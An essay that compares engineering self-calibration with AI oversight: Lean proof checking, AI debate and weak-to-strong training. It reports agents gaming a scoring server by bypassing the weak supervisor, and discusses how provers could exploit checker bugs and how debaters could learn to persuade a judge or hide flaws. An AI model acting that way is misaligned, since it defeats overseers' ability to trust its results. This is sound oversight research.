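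The formula also explains how skilled work can make a good plate worse. With k = 0.5 and b = 1, another round raises an object's error from 1 to 1.5. Holtzapffel warned that this can happen late in scraping. These figures assume that every round adds error in the same direction. If the additions vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, they partly cancel, and the error's standard deviation settles at 1/√(1 − k²), or about 1.15.

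Each pattern of error has its own k. Three ordinary fits reduce domes and hollows quickly, but they never reveal a twist that all three plates share, so k is 1 for that twist. If each round added 0.1 micrometres of twist to every plate, the plates would gain 2 micrometres of twist over twenty rounds while the machinist saw the fits improve. Progress on the errors a procedure can reveal is therefore not evidence about the errors it can't.

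### The five cases compared

The engineering cases have these features to different degrees, and every one of them falls short somewhere.

| Feature | Three plates | Reversal and shifting | Screw and nut | Divided circle | Near-equal standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison can test the target | Yes | Yes for shape, no for scale | Yes for even pitch, no for its size | Yes | Yes for equality and ratios, no for size |
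| Small differences show clearly | Yes, down to the thickness of the colour | Yes | Yes, the nut binds | Yes | Yes |
| Enough arrangements | With a quarter-turn and sliding | With the right turns and shifts | With a long, stiff nut | Yes | Yes for weights, no for clocks with shared disturbances |
| Errors hold still | At an even temperature | If handling does not bend the object | At a steady temperature | Under a constant load | Mostly; for clocks, only on average |
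| No harmful shared error | No, plates sag | Mostly; the sensor's scale error remains | No, nut and screw can share a wrong pitch | Mostly; constant offsets cancel | No, because of air, ageing and room temperature |
| Correction removes more than it adds | Yes, if split fairly evenly | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes for lapped blocks, not needed for weights |
| No response to the test | Yes, apart from bending | Yes, apart from handling | Yes, apart from heating | Partly; load changes index tables | Partly; current heats resistors |

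Less accurate tools can certify a more accurate one only if the target is testable, there are enough arrangements, the errors are stable, there is no harmful shared error, and the object does not respond to the test. If any of these conditions is missing, wrong results can agree perfectly. Outside knowledge can sometimes make up for a missing condition, as when an optician calculates the curve of a liquid surface or a laboratory buys a calibrated length.

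A fine comparison helps but isn't necessary. The method still works with a coarse one, but reaches its limit sooner. Making an accurate object in rounds requires corrections that remove more error than they add, but certifying one does not.

Evans and colleagues ended their survey by trying to identify what the methods share, hoping others would use it to develop new ones. Evans later continued this work with Vivek Badami in a tutorial for the American Society for Precision Engineering. The tutorial covered flatness, squareness, straightness, level, angle, linear scales and the balls on measuring probes. Most of the techniques needed only simple algebra and trigonometry.

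Hale lists the common requirements of reversal methods. Besides a turn that changes the sign of an error, they need an instrument with enough resolution, a repeatable machine, an object that keeps its shape, and a set-up that is symmetrical about the axis of the turn. The list omits repeated correction and objects that respond to a test, probably because reversal doesn't change the object and a straightedge doesn't react to an indicator.

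Ordinary workmanship is often good enough partly because, as Hale points out, small misalignments in a reversal usually lie in directions where their effect grows only with their square. Tilting a scale by one milliradian changes a 100 mm reading by 0.05 micrometres, but the same tilt causes an error of 100 micrometres if the probe sits 100 mm to one side of the scale. A good arrangement turns the second kind of error into the first. The same effect makes the ratio of Hamon's resistors accurate.

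### Temperature before thermometers

Philosophers of science have studied the problem of the first standard mostly through temperature. Hasok Chang asked how scientists could check the first thermometers when there was no thermometer to check them against. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, traces the stages Chang describes. People first judged heat by touch. They noticed that fluids generally expanded as they felt hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show whether one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers. People could then use thermoscopes to correct the sense of touch they had relied on to trust them. For example, caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but thermoscopes showed that they are colder in winter.

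Thermometers added numbers, on the assumption that equal rises of the fluid mark equal rises in temperature. The expansion rates of different fluids do not stay in proportion, so the assumption cannot hold for all of them. Scientists had to decide which fluid to trust, but as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put it, before anyone has built a thermometer "there is no thermometer to settle that question". In the mid-nineteenth century they chose air. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, stresses that the choice was more than a convention, because detailed experiments had shown that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others.

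The fixed points of the scale took work too. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that the Royal Society appointed a committee on thermometry in 1776, when the boiling point of water was still unsettled. Water with little dissolved gas can heat past its normal boiling point without bubbling, so the reading depended on the shape and material of the vessel, the position of the thermometer and what the observer counted as boiling.

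Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage of knowledge starts from the imperfect one before it, then helps to correct it. A machinist does something similar when using three poor plates to improve one another, but geometry had already defined "flat" before Whitworth had a flat plate. Nobody had an equally settled meaning for equal steps of temperature, so there was no fixed true value from which to measure e in the correction formula. Chang accepts this, writing that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth". Later stages count as better because they serve aims such as consistency and precision. That conclusion suits early thermometry better than it suits plates.

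### Calibration as a model

In *Calibration* (2017), Eran Tal starts from what laboratories do today and distinguishes an instrument's "indications", such as the position of a pointer, from measurement "outcomes", which are claims about the object. To infer an outcome from indications, a scientist needs a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings interact. Calibrating means building such a model, deriving predictions from it and testing them. The outcome is the range of values that makes the models predict best and agree best with one another. Tal concludes that standards help keep large networks of instruments consistent, but that calibration does not strictly need them.

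For example, an operator can measure a grid plate with marks whose exact positions are unknown, and solve for the errors of the plate and the stage together. The accuracy of the result depends on the model's assumptions. If the model assumes the plate is rigid but it bends, the calculation will attribute some of the bending to the stage.

World time relies heavily on modelling. As Isaac explains in discussing Tal's work, the second is defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of a transition in caesium atoms at absolute zero. No clock runs at absolute zero, so physicists use models to correct clock readings to that temperature. Coordinated Universal Time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, calculated after the fact, and clocks that have agreed well with the average in the past get more weight. Tal treats the success of this scheme as knowledge about how the instruments behave, and denies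 that anyone can divide it into a human part and a part that belongs to nature. The weighting alone would not protect the average from a shared disturbance, because if most of the clocks drifted together, they would pull the average with them and keep their weight.

### Agreement and truth

Instruments can agree with each other and all be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has direct access to true values, so scientists can only estimate accuracy by comparing inaccurate measurements, which may share a bias. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, asks whether a whole network of theory, models and instruments could be coherent, make successful predictions and still "have gotten detached from the truth".

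Jalloh is especially concerned with instruments that measure beyond the range of the ones used to calibrate them. A physicist checks a new pressure gauge against an old one over the range both can measure, then uses the new gauge at higher pressures. Comparing them over the shared range would not reveal a systematic error that begins only at higher pressures. The two gauges might even respond to different quantities that happen to rise together at first. Tal's dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), addresses the related question of when a disagreement between instruments is an error and when it means they measure different things. In Tal's view, scientists have to assume a common quantity before they can look for errors.

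Jalloh thinks they can do better than assume it. Both sides of a valid physical equation must have the same dimensions, so a force can never equal a length. This rule does not depend on the model of any particular gauge, so it offers a non-circular check. Jalloh shows how Percy Bridgman, a pioneer of high-pressure physics, used dimensional reasoning to find a source of systematic error. The check is limited, though, because a length that is 1 per cent too great has the same dimensions as the correct length.

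Checking an instrument against one that works on a different principle can catch more errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a mercury thermometer used to test whether objects expand when heated. The test looks circular because the thermometer itself relies on expansion. Allan Franklin and colleagues answered that the experimenter can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which works on another principle.

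Isaac builds a general defence on such cases. In the early twentieth century, physicists calculated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the jiggling of small particles in a liquid, the charge on oil drops, the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. The methods relied on different theories, and some treated as noise what others used as evidence, yet they arrived at similar values. Precision also improved, from two or three significant figures in early work to four by 1911 and more than nine by 2014. Scientists can rescue a classification by redrawing its categories, but they cannot redefine the distance between two numbers, so Isaac argues that convergence also depends on nature. The agreement supports the value of the constant, but as Isaac points out, all the methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so it was not independent evidence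 for that assumption.

Interferometry gave engineers a check of this kind, because a wavelength of light does not share the errors of lapped blocks or ground screws. More recently, Zimmermann and Ibaraki compared a self-calibration of a five-axis machine tool with a separate procedure, the R-Test, and found consistent results. This agreement is some evidence because the two results could have differed, as results did when Troughton examined Maudslay's screw and when the Belgian laboratory swapped its index tables.

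Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they share fewer sources of error. A warm room lengthens a steel block whether the engineer measures it with a gauge or with light. For flatness, an interferometer usually compares the surface with a reference flat, and opticians may have calibrated that flat by the three-flat test, which misses some errors. A pool of liquid is a more independent reference. Once the optician has allowed for the sag of the glass, comparing a flat with the liquid would reveal a twist that all three flats shared.

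## Proof checkers and debate: a weak judge facing a stronger prover

An optician can use a pool of liquid as a reference because gravity levels it, whatever the shape of the glass above. The rules of logic are a similar reference for mathematicians because they are the same whoever wrote the proof. A small computer program can use them to check proofs it could never have found.

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. The kernel does this without any insight into the mathematics, and it rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

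### A proof that no mathematician had checked

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with first row a, b and second row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, both combine products that take one entry from each row and column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts some of them.

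Computers can calculate determinants quickly. Valiant conjectured that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result that the permanent of an n × n table needs at least about 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3) of these operations, for some constant c. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

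The release consisted of a 70-page paper, credited to Claude alone, and about 73,000 lines of Lean. Faisal (2026) reported in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had yet checked the proof. The next day Fortnow called the result, for now, "the most important computational complexity result of the year".

In a calibration chain, the reference has to be more accurate than the instrument under test. Lean's kernel is far worse at mathematics than Claude, but it can still certify a proof Claude writes because checking a step is much easier than finding it.

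### What the kernel leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

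People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a definition accidentally described an object that cannot exist, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about all such objects.

Checking that a formal statement means what it should can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it. Many wrong versions would be false and so have no proof, but a version weaker than the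 real theorem could have one.

OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, so the Lean check does not settle whether the conjecture is true.

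The Lean version may also differ from the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that they do not correspond. The Lean check covers only the Lean version, so a mathematician who studies the written one may be learning an unchecked argument. OpenAI described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture about waves. The company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

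### When two checkers were wrong together

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently.

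*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain definitions. Nanoda made that check but skipped a different one, so both accepted the proof. Nanoda's bug had already been fixed, but Kumar had used a week-old copy without the fix. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its author had carried over that part of the design from Lean's kernel. Agreement between Lean and lean4lean on this point was therefore not independent evidence, just as two rulers copied from the same faulty master can't confirm each other's accuracy.

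In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that independent checkers had not been worth the effort, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI model to find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

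Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own soundness. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision, and proved that it can never accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that this assurance is partly circular because the official kernel checked the proof. A kernel bug would matter here only if it affected that particular proof. Bugs could also remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so the developers made a second version in another programming language. Breitner, who supervised Claude's work, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November.

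### Catching a prover with random questions

Lean's kernel checks every line of a proof. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power instead questions a prover whose computing power may be unlimited. The verifier picks its questions at random so the prover cannot prepare for them.

Suppose the task is to add up g(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 10, but the prover claims 12. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 8x + 1, which gives 1 when x = 0 and 9 when x = 1. Those add up to 10, so the prover has to send a false formula whose two values add up to 12, such as 8x + 2, which gives 2 and 10.

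The verifier now picks a random whole number below 1,000, say 57. The false formula gives 458, but the verifier calculates g(57, 0) + g(57, 1) as 171 + 286 = 457. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula gives the right value for at most one of the thousand possible numbers. The prover has to send the formula before it learns the number. Otherwise it could choose a false line that passes through the right point.

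With only four terms, the verifier could compute the sum itself. With 30 variables there are more than a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds, fixing one more variable at a random value in each. Unless it gets lucky, a prover that began with a lie must defend a new false value each round, until the verifier computes a single value of g and exposes the lie. Computational Complexity mentions a related use of random points, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which lets a computer quickly test whether a long algebraic calculation always gives zero.

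These methods require a claim in algebraic form, and claims about medical advice or the safety of a plan are not in that form. Debate instead uses a second AI system to choose which questions to ask.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors, and the judge's decisions are the training signal for both. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

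One of the paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
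| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 6 |
| 51–62 | 4 | 3 |
| 57–62 | 3 | 2 |
| 57–59 | 2 | 1 |
| 57 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 57 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 57 = 3 × 19. Doubling the range adds one more step.

Everyday questions don't divide as neatly. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might change sides after each statement, so the debate should continue until one debater can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

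Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. If one system offers a solution x and H checks it, the two can settle any problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Proof checking works this way. If Bob may reply with y, Alice wins when

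∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice can find a statement x for the question q that H accepts whatever Bob replies. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow as a power of the question's size, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and do not expect real systems to achieve its result. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the debate that the judge would have to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

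### Arguments that nobody can refute

In the prime example, Bob has to work out which half of Alice's count is wrong. If he cannot, Alice can win with a false answer.

Suppose Alice backs a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, each too hard for either debater to settle. Her opponent, Bob, knows the answer is false, so he knows at least one step must be false, but not which one. If he picks one at random, it will probably be sound, and Alice will win. The judge cannot fix this by ruling against every long and difficult argument, because true answers sometimes need one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it emerged without prompting in experiments Barnes described in 2020.

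*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers an earlier remedy that lets the honest side win with a polynomial number of steps even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people can judge, and they lose the advantage of focusing on one disputed point.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the example, Bob might give each of the 100 steps a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, its chance of being true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To defend the argument,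 Alice has to show that Bob was too doubtful about particular steps, and she can't do that reliably unless she knows more about them than he does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can find probabilities that she cannot fault on average. But Bob can also defeat some true arguments by lowering the probabilities of many steps, each by too little for Alice to contest. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the probabilities of the subclaims change slightly. A chain of 100 essential steps is not stable, but an argument that some software works may be stable if it relies on many overlapping tests, none of them decisive. When Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects the claim even if it is true.

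The first version of this theorem contained an error that came from its definition of stability. The corrected version, from July 2026, has six authors, three of whom found and repaired the error. Lean would presumably have rejected the faulty proof, but it could not have checked whether the new definition captures the arguments people care about.

### Sandwiching and the debate experiments

To test a method of oversight, researchers need questions with known answers that the overseers cannot answer alone. In sandwiching, non-experts use the method to judge an AI system's answers. The researchers withhold experts' answers until the end, then use them to score the non-experts' judgments. The method is called sandwiching because the system's ability lies between that of the two groups. For example, people with no medical training could judge an AI system's diagnoses after hearing a debate,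 and researchers could compare their verdicts with those of doctors.

Sandwiching tests an oversight method only on questions that experts can already answer. A method that passes may still fail on questions they can't, just as a new pressure gauge checked only over the old one's range may be inaccurate outside that range.

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge. Two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, revealing one pixel at a time. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels revealed, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport a pixel's value, and Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the debaters cannot reveal false evidence.

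Later experiments used questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the findings up to 2024. Debate could beat consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, because the debaters showed the judge passages of the hidden text. The gains over consultancy were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. The paper also warns that consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. In the paper's own experiments, which used tasks with checkable answers, debate helped weak judges.

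Other results from 2026 depend heavily on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two systems, collaboration beat debate by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse for stronger ones. This comparison covers only one pair of systems. The paper suggests that stronger judges can get useful information from a conflict that only confuses weaker ones.

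*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, on ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. The experiments accounted for judges' prior beliefs, so that existing knowledge would not count as a benefit of debate. People's judgements improved, but most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent (p = 0.068). Neither change is strong evidence by itself, because about two in 40 independent tests would give p below 0.05 even if debate made no difference. The gap between people and AI judges matters because human time is expensive and developers would like AI judges to decide most debates.

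### Two debaters and the third plate

Two debaters can agree and both be wrong, just as a domed plate and a hollow one can fit together though neither is flat. The debaters may have learned the same false answer from the same training data, in which case the judge hears no objection to it.

A third debater does not help in the way that a third plate does, because comparing two plates shows the sum of their errors, while comparing two answers shows only the difference. Let a, b and c be the errors in three answers to a question about a quantity. The differences a − b, b − c and c − a always add up to zero, so any one of them can be worked out from the other two. If all three answers are too high by 5, every difference is zero. A third debater can therefore expose an error shared by the first two only if it does not make the same error.

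Debate's equivalent of the third plate is a fact that the debaters cannot alter and the judge can check. In the prime example it is the number 57, and in the picture experiment it is a pixel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a dispute over a large piece of software that comes down to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can look up. In proof checking, every step is a fact of this kind. A debate reaches such a fact only if the debaters disagree. The scoring gives Bob a reason to look for errors in Alice's answer, but it cannot help him recognise an error they both believe.

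Proof checking has most of the seven features that let less accurate tools certify more accurate ones. Debate has fewer.

| Feature | Proof checking | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison can test the target | Yes for the proof, no for what the statement was meant to say | Only if the dispute ends in something the judge can check |
| Small differences show clearly | Yes, one invalid step is enough | Yes for a single false fact, no for a flaw hidden among many hard steps |
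| Enough arrangements | Yes, the kernel checks every step | Only if the opponent can find the right point to attack |
| Errors hold still | Yes, the file does not change | No, the debaters change as they train |
| No harmful shared error | Mostly, but checkers can copy one another's bugs | No, debaters can share false beliefs |
| Correction removes more than it adds | Yes, the prover can repair a rejected proof and the kernel checks all of it again | Uncertain, because debate makes some judges less accurate |
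| No response to the test | Partly, because a prover could look for bugs in the kernel | No, debaters learn what persuades the judge |

The last row affects the two methods differently. An AI system that cannot prove a theorem could try to exploit a bug in Lean instead. Breitner has not yet seen one do so without being asked. Once programmers know about a bug, they can fix it and recheck the old proofs with the kernel. A human judge's weaknesses are harder to fix. If a judge tends to believe confident speakers, training rewards both debaters for sounding confident, and more debates before the same judge only strengthen their habit.

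## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

A debate needs a judge who can follow the argument. In another approach, the overseer only labels examples as right or wrong, and may make many mistakes. A stronger model trains on these labels, and researchers measure how much of its full ability it shows. If it becomes more accurate than the overseer, they call the result weak-to-strong generalisation.

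### The gap and how much of it closes

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment for studying what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor.

The researchers first train the small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. Suppose 60 per cent of its labels are right. They then fine-tune a large model on those labels, which means giving further training to a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. It scores 72 per cent. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct answers, and it scores 80 per cent. The performance gap recovered is

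(72 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.6.

The weak labels therefore brought out 60 per cent of the large model's extra ability. A value of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. The measure is unreliable when the gap between those two scores is small. If the large model could reach only 64 per cent with correct labels, an error of one point in its score would change the result by 0.25 instead of 0.05. The calculation also needs ground truth, which nobody would have for tasks beyond human ability.

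Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The large models outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | Rewarding confident predictions |
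| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text without labels |

The poor result on chatbot replies matters most for oversight, because developers use models of human preference to train their assistants. The best result came from the language questions, where Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the large model for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. When the two models were closer in size, it sometimes made the result slightly worse.

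### Why the student can beat its supervisor

Suppose the task is to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. A large model has already learned many ways of sorting reviews, such as by sentiment, length or formality. If the supervisor's labels are right 60 per cent of the time and the mistakes are random, then in 1,000 reviews the labels match the correct rule on about 600 and an unrelated rule on about 500, give or take 16. The correct rule stands out, and a model that adopts it can be far more accurate than the labels. The supervisor only has to show the model which distinction to use, because the model can already recognise a favourable review.

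However, a model can also match all 1,000 labels by predicting whatever the supervisor would say. If the supervisor tends to call long reviews favourable, a model that follows this rule learns the same bias, and more labels strengthen it. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the labels should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and recover none of the gap.

Their results show this beginning to happen. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language questions, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

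High agreement between the two models is another sign of copying. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student repeats 54 of those right answers and 22 of the 40 wrong ones. The student is right on the other 18 questions the supervisor got wrong, so it gets 54 + 18 = 72 right and agrees with the supervisor on 54 + 22 = 76. A perfect student would agree on only 60. In the experiments, plain fine-tuning consistently produced high agreement, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

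That result is encouraging only if human mistakes are as hard to copy as a small model's. Burns and colleagues suspect that human mistakes will be easier to copy, because a future model will have learned a lot about how people judge things. They also warn that their models had read text by people who could already do the tasks. Abilities that no human has written about may be harder to bring out.

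### Research agents and a scoring server

In 2026 Anthropic gave the problem to its own AI models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports experiments with two small open models and a set of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then recovered 97 per cent in five days for about $18,000.

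One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93 per cent, uses a form of reversal. The model compares two replies, then compares them again in the opposite order. Averaging the results cancels a constant bias towards whichever reply comes first, but it doesn't remove a bias towards long replies, because each reply stays the same length when the order changes.

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the labels and returned a score. They therefore had the help of ground truth in choosing the method that reached 97 per cent. People overseeing a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no such server.

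Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that some agents also scored well without using the weak supervisor. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

The best legitimate method also worked on new data, recovering 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. The second-best recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They tried only one simple way of scoring the model's preferences, so the failure may not be fundamental, but it suggests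 that the high scores depended partly on the particular models and data.

### Labels that only have to agree

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. It gives each set D the score

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

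To find P, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples and records the probability the model gives the hidden label. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest. I is the number of contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between P and I and usually starts at 50.

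Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Claim 1 is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and claim 2 is the reverse. Claim 3 is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and claim 4 is the reverse. The probabilities in the table are made up and are the same for every label within a row, and each contradictory pair counts once.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | αP | Contradictions | Score |
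|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.30 | −241 | 0 | −241 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10 | 2 | −12 |

The last row scores best even though its labels contradict each other, because a label is easy to predict when all the others are the same. The program therefore repairs contradictions before it compares scores. On one set of chat preferences, the search almost always gave every example the same label unless the program enforced consistency.

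The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, which helps it escape a poor start. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The next table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on labels from outside.

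| Task | Model's own labels | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's choice for each pair) |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) |

People guessed the blogger's gender correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so on this task the method brought out an ability that training on human labels would not have. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

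In these experiments by Wen and colleagues, random mistakes in the labels harmed performance more than the model's own mistakes did. To compare them, the researchers flipped correct labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. They put the labels in the model's prompt, which holds only a limited number, so the random mistakes had less chance to average out. The model's own mistakes may also have done little extra harm, since it was likely to make them anyway.

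### What rules out the wrong labels

The first two rows of the table have opposite labels, but both are free of contradictions, and in both the answer about lying goes with the answer about cheating. Logic therefore can't be used to determine which row is right, just as a perfect fit between two plates doesn't establish whether both are flat or one is domed and the other hollow. With 100 such pairs of claims, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label them without contradiction.

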